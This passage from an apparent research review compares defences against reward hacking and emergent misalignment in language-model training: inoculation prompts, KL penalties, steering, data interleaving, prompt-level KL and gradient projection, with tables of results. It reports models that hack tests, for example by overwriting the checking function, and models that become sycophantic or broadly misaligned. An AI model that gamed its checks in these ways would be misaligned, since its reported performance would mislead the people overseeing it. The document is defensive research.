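In *Steering RL Training*, one inoculation prompt told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, and another described the loophole. Results varied widely between runs. Once the prompt was removed, some models hacked little, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the two prompts gave the most protection but also reduced coding skill the most.

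*Countdown-Code* (2026) had much better results with a prompt that described how to overwrite the checking function. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. Both studies' prompts described the loophole, so that can't explain the difference. The models in *Countdown-Code* were larger and the task was arithmetic instead of LeetCode, but nobody has tested which of these matters. A developer who knows the loophole well enough to describe it can often close it instead.

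### Emergent misalignment and the KL penalty

A common defence against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training data can cause, is a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's predictions close to the original's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σ q ln(q/p)

Here p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the trained model's. Suppose the only options are "yes" and "no", and the original model gives "yes" 90%. D is 0.04 if training lowers this to 80%, and 0.51 if training lowers it to 50%. The penalty adds λD to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength.

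Kaczér and colleagues compared this with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and interleaving, which mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. For interleaving, they tried both random examples and examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one does. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over four harmful datasets. "Narrow behaviour kept" is the rate of harmful answers on the training subject, relative to undefended training. The arithmetic column covers problems with swapped operators. The last column comes from the earlier GRPO experiment with a smaller model, which shows only the drawbacks of each defence.

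| Defence | Fall in broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour kept | Swapped arithmetic | Maths under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 34% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 91% | 49% | 0% | 88% |
| Preventative steering | 97% | 53% | 35% | 38–66% |
| Inoculation prompt | 42% | 93% | 36% | 91% |
| Interleaving, random | 87% | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| Interleaving, selected | 94% | 102% | 36% | not tested |

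Preventative steering prevented the most misalignment in fine-tuning but was by far the worst choice under GRPO. Selected interleaving prevented nearly as much misalignment in fine-tuning without blocking the narrow behaviour, using examples equal to only 5% of the training data.

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped operators because it applied to the training data, where the model couldn't learn new answers while keeping its old predictions. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues avoided this conflict by applying the penalty only to a separate set of about 300 examples of good behaviour. They compared seven methods when fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. The simple KL penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the two best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere, ahead of more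 elaborate methods that constrain the model's activations or weight updates.

That ranking didn't fully hold in their other experiment, where a small Gemma model became sycophantic after training on maths conversations in which the user was always right. A method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with the good examples did best there, though results varied a lot across six seeds.

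Just mixing the 300 examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment, even though Kaczér and colleagues succeeded with a similar number. Variety may explain the difference, because Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse set. Subject matter also made a difference, since only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about them. A few written examples of good behaviour may therefore cover as narrow a range of cases as a few written pairs do.

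An ordinary KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking. The GRPO runs by Wong and colleagues included a weak one throughout, and undefended models still learned to hack. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the original model in the penalty with the current one gave significantly better true performance than a single run with a weaker penalty. Measured rewards were similar, as expected, since k rounds of replacement should in theory end in the same place as one run with a penalty k times weaker.

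### Constraining training without naming the behaviour

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty to the prompt but not to the answer. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including in the prompt, so the method can compare the trained model's predictions there with the original model's. Hack rates stayed under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy on the real task was as good or better.

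This suggests that models learn to hack partly by changing how they process the task prompt. Two further experiments support that explanation. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer or reduce hacking, and steering on the prompt's tokens gave a better trade-off between hacking and accuracy than steering on the answer's tokens. Anyone with a direction from written pairs could just as easily steer on the prompt's tokens. However, the penalty restricts predictions, and a model could in principle change other information in its activations without changing those predictions.

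The other method restricts the weight updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train the model for a few supervised steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, they find the K output directions along which those steps changed it most, u₁ to u_K, with sizes σ₁ to σ_K. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

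G′ = UΛUᵀG

where the columns of U are the K directions and Λ weights each one by its share of the total size. Suppose the clean run changed a matrix along two axes out of three, with sizes 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and a gradient of (4, 4, 7) becomes (3, 1, 0).

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true performance without it.

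| Method | Best score | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached nearly the maximum reward through the loophole within about 50 steps. With K = 5 or 10, this did not happen for 200 steps, and with K = 1 it did not happen in all 400. Deng and colleagues describe this as delaying hacking, not preventing it. They report no repeated seeds. They also report no comparison with random directions, so some of the delay could come from confining the updates to a small subspace, whichever directions it contains.

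Grant and colleagues' model bypassed a block on one behaviour direction. The projection instead allows learning only along a few trusted directions, taken from a clean run. This leaves far fewer ways to bypass the restriction, but it also blocks any useful learning outside those directions.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before training starts. The results below come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

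| Method | What it needs | Result in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe, as a penalty | Labelled hacks from models that have learned to hack | 0% hacking over three seeds |
| Labelled gradient routing | Labels for some of the hacks | 1.6% over eight seeds |
| Judge, as a penalty | A description of the behaviour and a capable judge | Most runs hacked with one judge, fewer with stronger ones |
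| Inoculation prompt | A known behaviour, and preferably a known loophole | From almost none to almost complete hacking |
| Prompt KL penalty | A copy of the original model | Under 3% on three tasks |
| Trusted-direction projection | A short clean training run | Hacking delayed by 150 steps or more |
| Direction from 60 written pairs, as a penalty | A description of the behaviour and access to activations | 15–25% hacking |

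If labelled hacks are available, a probe is the better choice. If nobody knows what the misbehaviour will look like, written pairs are no use, and a constraint such as the prompt KL penalty makes more sense. The closest alternative to written pairs is a judge, which also requires describing the behaviour in advance and gave similar results in Wu and Tang's experiments.

Written pairs are the best choice when a judge is impractical. Each of the 400-step runs described above would need about 100,000 judgements. A projection score takes only one dot product per activation, and training already computes the activations. A developer may also be unable to send private data to a judge, or may be training a model more capable than any available judge.

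A direction kept out of training, suggested earlier as a check on another direction, could also check a judge. Because it relies on activations, it might fail on different rollouts than the judge does, but nobody has tested this.

Written pairs could also help find the first hacks to label. In the LeetCode environment, the first 20 steps produce about 5,000 rollouts, of which about five contain a hack or an attempt at one. A score as accurate as the deception probe would flag about 500 rollouts, including two or three of those five. Someone could read the 500 and label what they find as the first examples for a probe. A direction from a dozen pairs may well be less accurate than the deception probe, so that person might have to read more rollouts to find as many.
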